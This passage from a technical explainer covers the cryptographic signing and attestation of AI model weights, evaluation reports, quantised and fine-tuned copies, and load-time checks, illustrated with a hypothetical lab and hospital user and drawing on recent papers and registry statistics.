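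Hashes could also make redactions easier to check later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic allowed METR to say so, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could help other companies go faster. If METR included the hash of the full report in a signed public version, a regulator who later obtained the full text could confirm that nobody had altered it, though other readers would still have to trust METR's account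 of the evidence.

### When an unfavourable report is missing

A developer can also leave out a bad report, and readers can't tell from the signatures on the other reports that one is missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by Anthropic's August report, but only on the presumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

Part of the problem is how software combines attestations. GitHub made its verification monotonic, which means that once an artefact has passed, adding another attestation can't make it fail. This suits provenance, because otherwise a stranger could block a legitimate program by attaching a malformed attestation. But if safety reports followed the same rule, Dana's earlier pass would stand even if Farah later found a serious fault.

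CorvidLabs' *Policy reference* describes the opposite rule in a small developer tool. The tool's setting for trusted keys rejects a code change if any signed attestation on it fails to verify or uses an unlisted key. If strangers can add attestations, one of them can block the change by adding one that fails either check. Northlake's policy avoids this by ignoring unknown signers and letting only Dana and Farah block a release.

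If the software rejects a model only because of one negative report, anyone who can remove that report can get the model accepted. The BLOCK line in Northlake's policy therefore works only if the user receives every blocking report.

The REQUIRE lines don't have this weakness, because the software rejects Atlas if someone deletes Dana's favourable report. To account for later discoveries, Dana could sign a short-lived statement each month that she still stands by her result. If she finds a fault, she stops signing, and Atlas fails the check once the last statement expires. CorvidLabs' tool has a similar setting for the maximum age of the newest attestation.

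A required list covers only the evaluators named on it. If Northlake writes the list, it can leave out Farah because she is strict, so Ines should get the list from her own organisation or an accreditor. The list also doesn't stop Northlake from running a test 20 times and publishing only the best result. Dana could make that harder by signing a notice before each run that includes the model's hash and the test plan, so that a missing result would be noticeable. A verification summary doesn't show what was left out either, because its optional list of inputs covers only the attestations that the checker used.

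### SCITT transparency services

The Internet Engineering Task Force has developed a general design for public records of such claims, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). It works much like Sigstore's log but accepts signed statements about any kind of product and leaves their contents to the people who use it. For Dana's report:

1. Dana signs a statement that names her as the issuer and Atlas as the subject.
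2. She sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against the service's registration policy, including who may register statements.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a signed receipt.
4. Ines's software checks Dana's signature and the receipt.

If Dana registers an unfavourable report, Northlake can't quietly remove it, and a monitor that reads the whole log can alert Ines to it. This works only if Dana is free to register reports herself. If her contract lets only Northlake submit them, Northlake decides which reports appear in the log.

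Ines also can't rely on receipts alone, because a receipt proves that one report is in the log but doesn't show whether the log contains another report about the same model. Logs usually store entries in order of arrival, so proving that there is no other report requires searching all of them. Her software should query a monitor for every report from Dana or Farah on this hash, and refuse to continue if the monitor doesn't respond. Even then, registration shows only that someone made a claim, since the service doesn't check whether the claim is true.

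### OMS version 2 and the deleted line

Model signing currently needs a separate file for each attestation. Mihai Maruseac says on the OpenSSF podcast that a model with a long chain of transformations might come with a few weight files and tens of files of signatures and attestations. Version 2 of OMS is meant to hold all the signatures and attestations, including test scores, in one file.

The initial proposal was a JSON Lines document, a text file with one signed attestation per line. SLSA recommends the same format for bundles of attestations. Dana could add her line without asking Northlake to sign again. Maruseac acknowledges that somebody could delete a line and that some tools won't understand every predicate type. When he spoke in 2026, the group had not settled on a format.

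Northlake could sign the whole file, so that any deletion would break the signature. But then Northlake decides what goes in, and Farah can't add a report later. Alternatively, each line could contain the hash of the line before it. That would expose a deletion in the middle, but not the removal of the last few lines, which would hold the most recent reports. A signed count of the lines, kept outside the file, would expose that too if someone other than Northlake maintained it.

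The user's policy is a better place for the protection. If it requires a recent report from Dana, deleting her line makes the check fail, whatever the file format. To detect the deletion of reports that the policy doesn't require, the software has to consult a source that the publisher doesn't control. A tool that skips unknown predicate types could also miss a warning about a fault, so OMS could let signers mark certain attestations as critical, as X.509 does with some fields. Software that didn't understand a critical attestation would then have to reject the model.

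### Letting hardware or a proof vouch for a test

Other designs reduce how much users must trust the person who ran the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that protects programs and data from the machine's own operator. The chip signs a hash of the program it has loaded, with a key that the chip maker certifies. For a model with secret weights and a test with secret questions, the process is roughly:

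1. Northlake and Dana agree on the test program and its hash.
2. Each checks the chip's signed hash, then sends the protected program its own secrets: Northlake sends the weights and Dana the questions.
3. The program hashes both, runs the test, and outputs the score with the hashes.
4. The user checks the chip's signature, the program's hash and the model's hash.

Neither side has to show the other its secrets. The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In the triple, the signer is now a chip running a particular program, so the policy has to list acceptable programs and chip makers. Users still have to trust that the program grades answers properly and that nobody has extracted the chip's key. The second assumption is hard to justify if Northlake owns the machine. In October 2025, the TEE.fail researchers extracted such keys from Intel systems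 using physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000.

With zero-knowledge proofs, verifiers don't have to trust the chip maker. Such a proof shows that a computation gave a stated result without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) combines proofs of a model's answers into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score on public questions. Northlake first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and the proofs show that the committed weights produced every answer.

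The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 questions would take more than ten days on one system. Later systems may be faster, but frontier models are much larger. Users must also confirm that the committed weights are the ones they are using. If another model or a person grades the answers, the proof does not cover the grading unless someone proves that step too.

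Atlas's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun a public test on it, which is simpler than using either method. Hardware is more useful when the questions have to stay secret, and proofs are more useful when the weights have to. Both could support a narrow claim about a score, but much of the work behind a safety judgement isn't a computation that either method could check. METR's October assessment, for instance, drew on interviews with Anthropic's staff. Neither method would reveal that Northlake had run the test several times and kept the best score.

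### What laws and codes require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring signed evaluation reports. Its Annex IV says the technical documentation for a high-risk AI system must include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". It doesn't require a cryptographic signature or a hash of the model. These duties don't yet apply, and they cover systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, not general-purpose models as such.

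Rules for the most capable models focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that have joined it to send regulators a safety report on each of their most capable models, and in many cases to involve independent evaluators. Neither requires a digital signature on an evaluation.

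Technical standards also leave a gap. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed records for training data, weights, quantised copies, deployments and individual outputs, and maps them to articles of the AI Act. The draft has no record type for evaluations, and the articles it lists don't call for cryptographic signatures. It was an individual proposal, due to expire on October 2, 2026.

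A developer could meet the signature requirement in Annex IV with its own key, since the people responsible for the tests may be its employees. For the most capable models, a regulator could ask for two signed reports on the same hash, one from the developer and one from an evaluator whom the developer can't dismiss or veto.

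## Who may sign checkpoints, quantised models and fine-tuned models

An evaluation report covers one set of weights, which its signer identifies by hash. Northlake's cluster may save hundreds of checkpoints before Atlas 1.0. After the release, other people will compress Atlas to fit on smaller computers or train it further. Each of these versions has its own hash, so neither Dana's report nor the release officers' signatures cover it.

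### A key for each training run

Large training jobs sometimes crash, so the training service saves checkpoints regularly and restarts from the latest one. Because the service signs checkpoints automatically, its key has to stay online and should have little authority. Northlake can limit the key to one training run and a short period.

In the trust schema, limiting the key to one run takes a small change. The training key's name used to include a server, and now it includes the run instead:

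```
#trainer:    #lab/"trainer"/model/run/#KEY    <= #trainDesk
#checkpoint: #lab/"checkpoint"/model/run/step <= #trainer
```

Because `run` must have the same value in both names, a key for run 7 can't sign a checkpoint of run 8. The training desk can also certify a new key each day, so a thief who copies Tuesday's key can forge checkpoints of only one run, and only until Wednesday. A job may need to restart from last week's checkpoint, whose certificate has expired, so the cluster needs a trusted record of when each signature was made. Otherwise the thief could keep using the old key and backdate the signatures.

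Published designs give these keys a wider scope. Sharif proposes one signing key per model family, valid for months, with the run's identifier as a field in the signed record. Anyone who stole that key could sign for any run. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which presents a platform that trains models and signs a record of each job, suggests that in production each organisation or project could hold its own key and register the public key. Northlake would need another level of keys below the organisation or project.

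### The check before training resumes

If someone alters a saved checkpoint and the job restarts from it, the training service will sign every later checkpoint without detecting the change, and all of them may carry its effects. Insiders are a real risk. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a case at ByteDance in which an intern sabotaged the company's models.

Before restarting, the training program should do the following:

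1. Take the run and step number from the cluster's own record of saved checkpoints. The storage folder is a poor source, because someone could have put an older checkpoint in place of the latest.
2. Check the signature, and check that the signed name matches that run and step.
3. Hash every file and compare the results with the manifest. Besides the weights, a checkpoint contains the optimiser's state (running statistics that help set the next adjustment to the weights) and the position in the training data. A change to either would affect the rest of the run.
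4. Load the same bytes that it hashed.

The last step, loading the verified file, is easy to get wrong because someone could replace the file after it is checked. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool that checks models before running them locally, warns that its check can't rule this out. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn of a similar gap, yet the loader in their sample code hashes the file and then reads it from disk a second time. Northlake can copy the checkpoint to storage that nobody can modify and check it there, or hash the weights after they reach the GPU, the processor that does the training.

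### What hashing and signing cost

Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to sign a model. Gan and Ghodsi timed GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights. Saving the model took 34 seconds, and hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. The signing step itself took about 9 milliseconds. *Modelstamp* reports a similar hashing speed of 3.3 seconds per gibibyte. At that rate, hashing a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes.

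Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the GPU, where they already are during training. Its fastest method was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on a CPU, depending on the model and hash function. For SHA-256, the speedup was at most about 30 times on the main test GPU, because recent CPUs have special instructions for that function. The method needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs estimate that GPU hashing would cut the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds.

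Hashing speed matters most if training has to stop for the hash. Northlake could let training continue while another process hashes the saved file, but someone could alter the file before that process reads it. Hashing in GPU memory before saving avoids this risk.

Sentry also copies the private key into GPU memory and signs there, which Northlake shouldn't do. Signing is quick enough that a separate service can do it with little delay. This keeps the key away from the training code, for the same reason that a build shouldn't hold its own signing credential.

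Sentry produces a digest by hashing small blocks of the weights and combining the results in a Merkle tree, so a verifier has to build the same tree instead of computing an ordinary file hash.

### Promoting a checkpoint to a release

When Northlake decides to publish a checkpoint, nobody should widen the training key's scope. The release officers should instead sign the checkpoint's hash anew, under the name of the release, and keep the training signature as a record of origin. For Atlas 1.0:

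1. The officers choose step 41000 of run 7 and take its hashes from the manifest that the training service signed.
2. Dana tests those weights and signs a report that includes their hash.
3. A program checks the training signature, the report and the hashes.
4. Two officers sign a manifest with the same weights under the name Atlas 1.0.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) calls the program in step 3 a promotion gate. Its proposed gate would check a model before training, fine-tuning or deployment, then allow it, block it, or quarantine it if the evidence is insufficient. The paper outlines experiments but reports no results.

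*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) lists ways a team could get an unready model through such a gate. The team might present test results for an earlier version, rely on expired evidence, sign its own results, or declare a lower risk level so that fewer checks apply. Northlake's gate can catch the first three by comparing hashes, dates and signers. Someone outside the team should set the risk level.

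The released files often differ from the checkpoint even when the weights are the same, because the release omits the optimiser's state and may use another file format. Comparing whole files therefore fails, but Northlake can compare tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a model's layers. A tensor's hash stays the same after repackaging if the numbers and their order don't change. Sentry can produce a hash for each tensor, and signing the longer list of hashes still took less than 40 milliseconds in its tests.

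A chain of signed checkpoints doesn't prove that the training happened as Northlake describes. In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer records checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats part of the training to see whether it leads to the next checkpoint. But *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work showing that a dishonest trainer can forge records that pass this test with less work than honest training takes.

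### Quantisation and the original signature

Training commonly leaves each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantisation stores it in fewer bits, often four, so that the model fits on a laptop. A typical converter divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a small whole number. The program that runs the model multiplies this number by the scale to recover roughly the original value. To choose better scales, the converter may first run the model on sample text and record which weights affect the results most in an "importance matrix".

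Someone other than the developer often quantises a model. On Hugging Face, volunteers and companies publish many quantised models in GGUF, the file format used by the free program llama.cpp.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained a model file. None of the 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes. The source weights and any importance matrix were available for up to 148 of them, but none recorded how the conversion program had been built, and GGUF has no field for this.

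This result doesn't mean that nobody can reproduce the files. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by the same publisher. The information on the repository pages was enough for only one. They then supplied two settings that the pages omitted:

- The recipe, which states how many bits each tensor gets. A label such as Q4_K_M suggests one standard recipe, but the publisher had changed it for some models.
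- Floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that lets the processor combine a multiplication and an addition into one step. The combined step rounds differently, so the converter may choose a different scale.

With both settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86, the usual kind of PC and server processor, and five matched on arm64. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the machine it is built on, and none of the tested configurations reproduced it.

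Liu and Tsai also recomputed an importance matrix from the same text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, so a converter has to publish the matrix itself.

Much of the gap would be easy to close for new files. Turning contraction off gave identical files on both kinds of processor for all four formats in the main test, with no measurable loss of quality. A proposed change to llama.cpp would turn it off, but the developers had not merged it by September 2026.

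### Why the converter's signature isn't enough

Suppose a converter called Kestrel publishes a 4-bit version of Atlas and signs it. The signature shows that the file came from Kestrel, but not that Kestrel started from Atlas 1.0 or converted it faithfully, because Kestrel's key can sign any file. Northlake's signature on the original doesn't show this either, because only Kestrel's claim connects the two files' hashes.

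Northlake could sign every format itself. Users would then need only Northlake's key, and the company could test each version before signing it. But two officers would have to approve each version, and one repository in Liu and Tsai's trial offered 23 quantised versions of a single small model. Users who wanted a format that appeared after the release would also have to wait for Northlake to sign it.

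Kestrel could instead sign under its own name and include a manifest of the inputs. In simplified form, with shortened hashes:

```
name      kestrel/atlas-1.0-q4_k_m
output    sha256 c81e...
source    sha256 9f2c...   (manifest of Atlas 1.0)
recipe    sha256 77d0...   (bits for each tensor)
imatrix   sha256 e3b5...   (importance matrix)
text      sha256 5a19...   (tokenizer and chat template)
tool      llama.cpp b10603, x86, contraction off
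signer    KESTREL
```

Others can now repeat the conversion, but unless somebody does, users still have to trust Kestrel. Sharif's proposed record for quantised models includes the hashes of the source, the output and the conversion program. According to Liu and Tsai, none of the specifications they examined, including Sharif's, requires the importance matrix or describes the program's build well enough for others to recreate it.

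Kestrel should also record any step between Northlake's files and the files it started from. GGUF converters usually repackage the original weights and then quantise the repackaged copy. Liu and Tsai repeated the repackaging for one model and reproduced the published file exactly.

### Independent rebuilders

The third option is to accept a converted file only if several independent parties rebuild it and get the same hash. This is practical for llama.cpp because it quantises on an ordinary processor and doesn't retrain the model. Liu and Tsai propose that rebuilders sign their results, including any mismatches, and publish them in a transparency log, so users don't have to rebuild the file themselves.

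A near match between weights isn't enough to show that a conversion is honest. Sharif proposes that verifiers check that the error in each layer stays within set limits, which can catch careless damage. But in one comparison, Liu and Tsai found that honest conversions with different compiler settings differed in about 0.2% of the weights. They also showed that deliberate changes small enough to look like this normal variation can still change a model's answer.

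Checking a random sample is also weak against small changes. If a file has N blocks, someone has altered m of them, and a rebuilder checks k at random, the chance P of finding at least one satisfies:

1 − e^(−km/N) ≤ P ≤ km/N

A 1% sample has at least a 95% chance of detecting 300 altered blocks but only a 1% chance of detecting a single one, so rebuilding the whole file is safer.

The rebuilders must also start from the original weights. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) found the same quantised weights for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini in four places under different names. A user comparing them might have taken them for four independent conversions.

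Even an exact rebuild doesn't show that the model works. Patodiya tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Seven of them each solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. She rebuilt five of these seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched, so those five files were faithful conversions even though they failed almost every task.

Four of the five were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B that solved no tasks. Adding an importance matrix raised the scores of three of them to between 76 and 113. Qwen, the developer, had published its own files at two of the four quantisation levels, and these solved 102 and 125 tasks.

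For heavily compressed models, the developer's own signature seems preferable, if the developer tests them before signing. For other formats, Northlake could publish the recipe and importance matrix and let outside parties rebuild the files and confirm the results. In either case, Ines at the hospital should require an evaluation of the converted file, because a report on the original weights doesn't cover it.

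A rebuild also can't detect harmful behaviour that was already in the source weights, including behaviour that appears only after quantisation, because a faithful conversion would reproduce it.

### What each trust model can express

Atlas may now have several makers, and Ines needs to know which of them did what. The trust models differ in how much of that history they can check:

| Trust model | What it can require | What it leaves open |
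|---|---|---|
| Certificate hierarchy | Northlake has approved Kestrel's key for conversions | Which weights Kestrel used |
| Web of trust | People Ines relies on have confirmed that the key is Kestrel's | Whether Kestrel may convert Atlas, and which weights it used |
| Trust schema | A converter's key signs only converted models, with the source hash in the name | Whether the output really came from that source |
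| TUF | Two of three rebuilders list the same hash for the file | Which source they used, unless they sign a separate record |
| in-toto | Two of three rebuilders report the same input and output, and the input matches the release | Whether the rebuilders worked independently |

In-toto fits best because its rules connect one step's output to the next step's input. Northlake or Ines could add a step to the layout from the section on delegated roles, with Finch and Heron as the other two rebuilders:

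```
quantise: keys KESTREL FINCH HERON, threshold 2
  in      MATCH atlas.json WITH PRODUCTS FROM release
          ALLOW atlas.imatrix
  out     CREATE atlas-q4.gguf
```

As before, the full layout also needs `REQUIRE` and `DISALLOW` rules. It should also specify the hash of the importance matrix, or the rebuilders could agree on a file made with a bad matrix.

Spoczynski and Melara worry that checking dozens of makers' signatures will slow down deployment. The signature checks are unlikely to cause much delay, since Sentry checked 128 signatures in 128 milliseconds. Hashing the model takes far longer, but the user has to do it only once for each file.

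### Fine-tuned models

A fine-tuner changes the weights on purpose, so Northlake's officers shouldn't sign the result as a faithful copy of Atlas. If Kestrel trains Atlas further on medical texts, it should sign the result as kestrel/atlas-medical and include the hash of the version it started from. Dana's report doesn't apply to the new model, because further training can remove the refusals she tested.

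Rebuilding is much harder here because the rebuilders would need Kestrel's training data, which may include patient records, and would have to repeat the whole training run with exactly the same arithmetic. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that would show which data batches and updates a fine-tuner used. Such a proof could support Kestrel's account of its training, but wouldn't show that the data was good or that the model is safe.

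Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small additional file called an adapter. This makes the chain easier to check. Northlake's signature still covers the base model, and Kestrel signs the adapter together with the base model's hash. Ines's software verifies both signatures before combining the files. If Kestrel merges the adapter into the weights and distributes only the merged file, Northlake's signature does not cover it.

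In a third kind of fine-tuning, the fine-tuner changes some layers and freezes the rest. Hashes for each layer, like those Sentry produces, let a user confirm that the frozen layers still match Northlake's original. Kestrel remains responsible for the layers it changed.

### Files that the signature must cover

A signature on the weights alone doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, argue that developers routinely verify weights but leave templates, configuration files and wrapper scripts (programs that prepare the input or process the output) weakly protected. The paper doesn't measure how common this is.

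A model also depends on its configuration file and chat template. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), Hugging Face's Transformers software needs the configuration file to reconstruct a model's architecture before it can load the weights. Patodiya found two community model files that lacked a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The models solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks without the template, and 98 and 101 with the right template and the same weights.

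Northlake's signed manifest for Atlas should therefore include:

- every weight file
- the configuration file and default settings for generating text
- the tokenizer and chat template
- any script that loads the model or processes its input or output.

A converter should add the recipe and the importance matrix, and the maker of an adapter should add the hash of the base model.

GGUF can store the tokenizer and template in the same file as the weights, so a signature on the whole file covers them too. But a rebuilder who compares only the tensors doesn't check them. Liu and Tsai did this when they rebuilt quantised files, because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's file path on the converter's computer into the rest of the file. Patodiya also compared only the tensors. Rebuilders who do this should separately compare the tokenizer and template with the ones Northlake signed.

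The hospital's software supplier may add its own wrapper, which Northlake never sees. The supplier should sign the wrapper together with the hash of the model it is meant for, so Ines's software can refuse to run the wrapper with any other model.

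## Whether signing rules are written correctly and checked

Northlake can sign every file that affects how Atlas behaves, but this protects users only if somebody writes a correct rule about who may sign and the users' software applies it. Some people want each rule to specify the repository, workflow and branch, because an attacker can exploit any detail left out. Others prefer simple rules, which people are more likely to write, understand and keep switched on.

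### Precise rules and false alarms

The best evidence for both sides comes from npm. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has had an optional setting that refuses a release backed by weaker evidence than an earlier release. The setting ranks trusted publishing highest, then a provenance attestation, then no evidence. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) retroactively applied this rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials.

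The rule caught 17 releases, but the attackers could have gotten 15 of them through by adding evidence. For 13 of the 15, an attestation from the attackers' own repository would have been enough, because pnpm checks what kind of evidence a release has but not which repository it came from. A rule that required the project's own repository would have blocked those attestations. In the Red Hat case the repository was correct, and only a rule about the branch would have exposed the attacker's packages.

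Precise rules can raise many alerts, however. Santos-Grueiro also tested a rule that raises an alert when the signer's full name changes between releases. Over about two and a half years of releases, it raised at least one alert for 125 of 165 packages (75.8%). The name includes the Git branch or tag (a label for one version of the files), and many projects sign each release from a new tag. When the rule ignored the branch or tag, the detail that would have exposed the Red Hat attack, only 23 packages (13.9%) had alerts.

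False alarms lead people to weaken their rules. Even pnpm's coarser setting blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One security fix that a maintainer published by hand caused 14 of the 16 failures. Of 4,516 public GitHub repositories that use the setting, 37.1% have added exemptions, and 290 exempt whole packages. Exempting all of axios, a popular JavaScript library, to allow its maintainers' version 0.30.3 would also have allowed an attacker's version 0.30.4.

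A much simpler rule, refusing every release less than a day old, did better on the same attacks. It would have blocked 36 of the 41, because the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting helps less with altered model weights, because outsiders may not notice the problem within a day. Mihai Maruseac notes on the OpenSSF podcast that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious.

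Many of the alerts occur because the software has to guess the rule from past releases. Northlake knows which workflow and branch it uses, so it can publish a precise rule that causes no false alarms until its release process changes. For users without such a rule, Santos-Grueiro suggests requiring the same repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking the branch for projects that sign from several maintained branches. If Northlake signs from tags, it has to restrict who can create them, because someone with a stolen account could otherwise make a tag as easily as the Red Hat attacker made a branch.

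### Who signs models and who checks

In July 2026 several publishers and hubs signed models, but checking was still mostly left to the user:

| Place | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NGC | NVIDIA, for every model it publishes there | Users, by running a command |
| Kaggle | Kaggle's upload library, as the publisher uploads | Kaggle's servers; users can repeat the check |
| IBM Granite | IBM, as an experimental feature | Users, by running a command |
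| Hugging Face | Publishers who choose to sign their commits | Hugging Face, which shows a "Verified" badge |
| PyTorch and JAX, which load and run models | Not applicable | No check of OMS signatures built in |
| Ollama | Not applicable | No check of OMS signatures built in |

Maruseac describes checks in PyTorch and JAX as a possible future step and says volunteers could add support to tools like Ollama. Even then, Northlake's own signature wouldn't cover the quantised files that people usually run locally, as Liu and Tsai point out.

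### Signing in four registries

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, examined about 476,000 packages released between 2015 and 2023. For 2023 they found:

| Registry | Policy on signing | Files or versions signed | Valid among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged programs) | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
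| PyPI (Python) | Optional until May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models, counted by commit) | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that requiring signatures increases their number and that good tools improve their quality. Well-known attacks, such as the 2020 compromise of the software company SolarWinds, had no clear effect on either. The first signature seems to be the hardest step. On Hugging Face, a commit had a 0.07% chance of being signed, but a 15.1% chance if the same repository already had a signed commit.

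The validity figures somewhat understate the quality of signing on Maven and PyPI, because the study counted a signature as a failure if its key had expired after signing. Docker Hub had a perfect score because its tool doesn't let anyone upload an invalid signature. No registry in the study combined such a tool with a requirement to sign. Kaggle comes close, since its upload library signs without extra work by the publisher.

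These figures no longer describe PyPI, which replaced PGP signatures with Sigstore attestations after an audit found few usable keys. Adoption of the newer method is still low overall, at between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages across PyPI, npm and the main Rust and Ruby registries, according to *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026). Among npm packages with regular releases, Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 51.4% of popular ones but 25.9% of a random selection.

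### Why engineers leave signatures unchecked

Even among specialists, signing software is far more common than checking signatures. Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024). All 18 said their organisations signed their final products. Only three described checking signatures on software from outside, and only two, both from the same organisation, checked a build's signature before deploying it.

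The practitioners explained that open-source components often have no signature, and that knowing who signed one doesn't show whether that person is trustworthy. Many teams rely on code review and vulnerability scans instead. The most common technical complaint was about managing keys, including getting public keys to the people who need them. One engineer said "I don't think much would really happen" if colleagues stopped signing their changes.

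The sample is small, and the researchers recruited many participants through a conference committee and professional contacts. But the participants worked in software security, so ordinary development teams probably check even less.

Official advice has also focused on publishers. *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) sets out four levels of security for registries. Support for build provenance appears only at the highest level, and no level requires the installing program to verify a signature, so a registry could reach the highest level even if its users' installing programs never checked an attestation.

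These findings partly favour simple rules, because if even specialists rarely check signatures by hand, a rule that each user has to look up and type will protect few people, however precise it is. Software has to apply the rule automatically, and then users never have to see its complexity.

### Models that arrive after the check

Companies often run models on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers. Kubernetes can already refuse a program without an approved signature, but Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, shows that models usually escape this check. He studied KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. When a company asks KServe to run a model:

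1. The request gives the model's address, such as a storage folder or a Hugging Face repository.
2. Kubernetes applies the company's policies to the request. It can check signatures on the container images, which are the packaged programs that the request lists.
3. After approval, a helper program called the storage initializer downloads the model.
4. The model server loads the files.

The policy check in step 2 happens before the model arrives, so it can't examine the weights. If an intruder has replaced the files in the storage folder, KServe will run the replacements.

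Kliukovkin has proposed putting the check in the storage initializer, which downloads the files. It would compare the files with an expected hash or verify their OMS signature before the model server could load them. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

He timed hashing on one cloud machine with files of 2, 14 and 140 gigabytes. The largest, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, took 37 minutes to download. Hashing the data as it arrived changed this by less than 0.1%, while hashing it afterwards added 53.4%, or about 20 minutes. He didn't time the signature check, which takes the same time regardless of the model's size. A company that rejects load-time checks because they are slow may therefore only need to hash the data during the download instead.

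The check would run once, when the service starts. Another program that shares the same storage could still change the files later.

Companies can instead package a model as a container image, so that its reference appears in the request and Kubernetes can check it in step 2. Existing checking tools need custom settings to do this. The format also makes later starts faster, because each computer keeps a copy of the image. In Kliukovkin's tests, starting another copy of the 140-gigabyte model took 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when KServe downloaded it again from storage. The first start took about twice as long as an ordinary download. Companies might adopt the format for its speed and find signature checks easier to add afterwards.

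### Three mistakes in a policy for Atlas

Suppose users' software checks the signature that Northlake's automated release workflow makes through Sigstore. Whoever writes the policy for this check could easily make any of three mistakes.

**A wildcard identity.** To avoid typing a workflow's full name, the policy's author might use a pattern in which an asterisk stands for any text. The table shows two such patterns, both following `https://github.com/`, beside the exact name:

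| Signer | `northlake*` | `northlake/atlas/*` | Exact name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas release workflow, main branch | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Atlas training workflow | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Atlas release workflow, throwaway branch | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Borealis release workflow | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| A stranger's account, northlake-models | Accept | Reject | Reject |

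The first pattern is dangerous because of one missing slash, which lets in anyone who registers a name beginning with "northlake".

This mistake is hardest to make in TUF because each role lists actual keys, although its file patterns can still be too broad. A separate OpenPGP keyring for each job also lists actual keys. In a trust schema, the shared variable `model` keeps Borealis officers from signing Atlas, but replacing it with an underscore in the rule for officers' keys removes that protection. A certificate check that specifies only Northlake's root is a wildcard, since it accepts every signer in the company.

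A hospital's script might check that Atlas has a valid signature but not who made it. With Sigstore, any stranger could then sign an altered model, and the script would accept it. A private root or a GnuPG keyring would block the stranger's signature but still accept signatures from the training service and Dana, as the four test signatures showed.

This mistake is harder to make with TUF and trust schemas because they use the artefact's name to determine which signers to accept. Their ordinary checks do not count a signature from an unlisted signer as success.

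Kliukovkin's proposed policy also checks the model's name and, where available, its version, so that nobody can substitute another model from the same signer.

**A missing rule that defaults to acceptance.** Northlake's policy covers checkpoints, releases and reports. A year later the company starts to publish adapters, and nobody adds a rule for them. The user's program contains these lines:

```
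rule = rules.get(artefact.type)
if rule and not rule.accepts(artefact):
    reject()
load(artefact)
```

For an adapter, `rule` is empty, so the program skips the rejection and loads the file, even if no one signed it. Changing the second line to `if not rule or not rule.accepts(artefact):` makes the program reject anything without a rule.

A model should not start if its signature is missing or the checking program crashes. Kliukovkin's proposal requires this in its "enforce" mode, because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature. The attacker can still delete it to stop the model from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. The proposal also has a "warn" mode, which reports a failure but starts the model anyway. He intends it only for a short transition and says it provides no guarantee of integrity.

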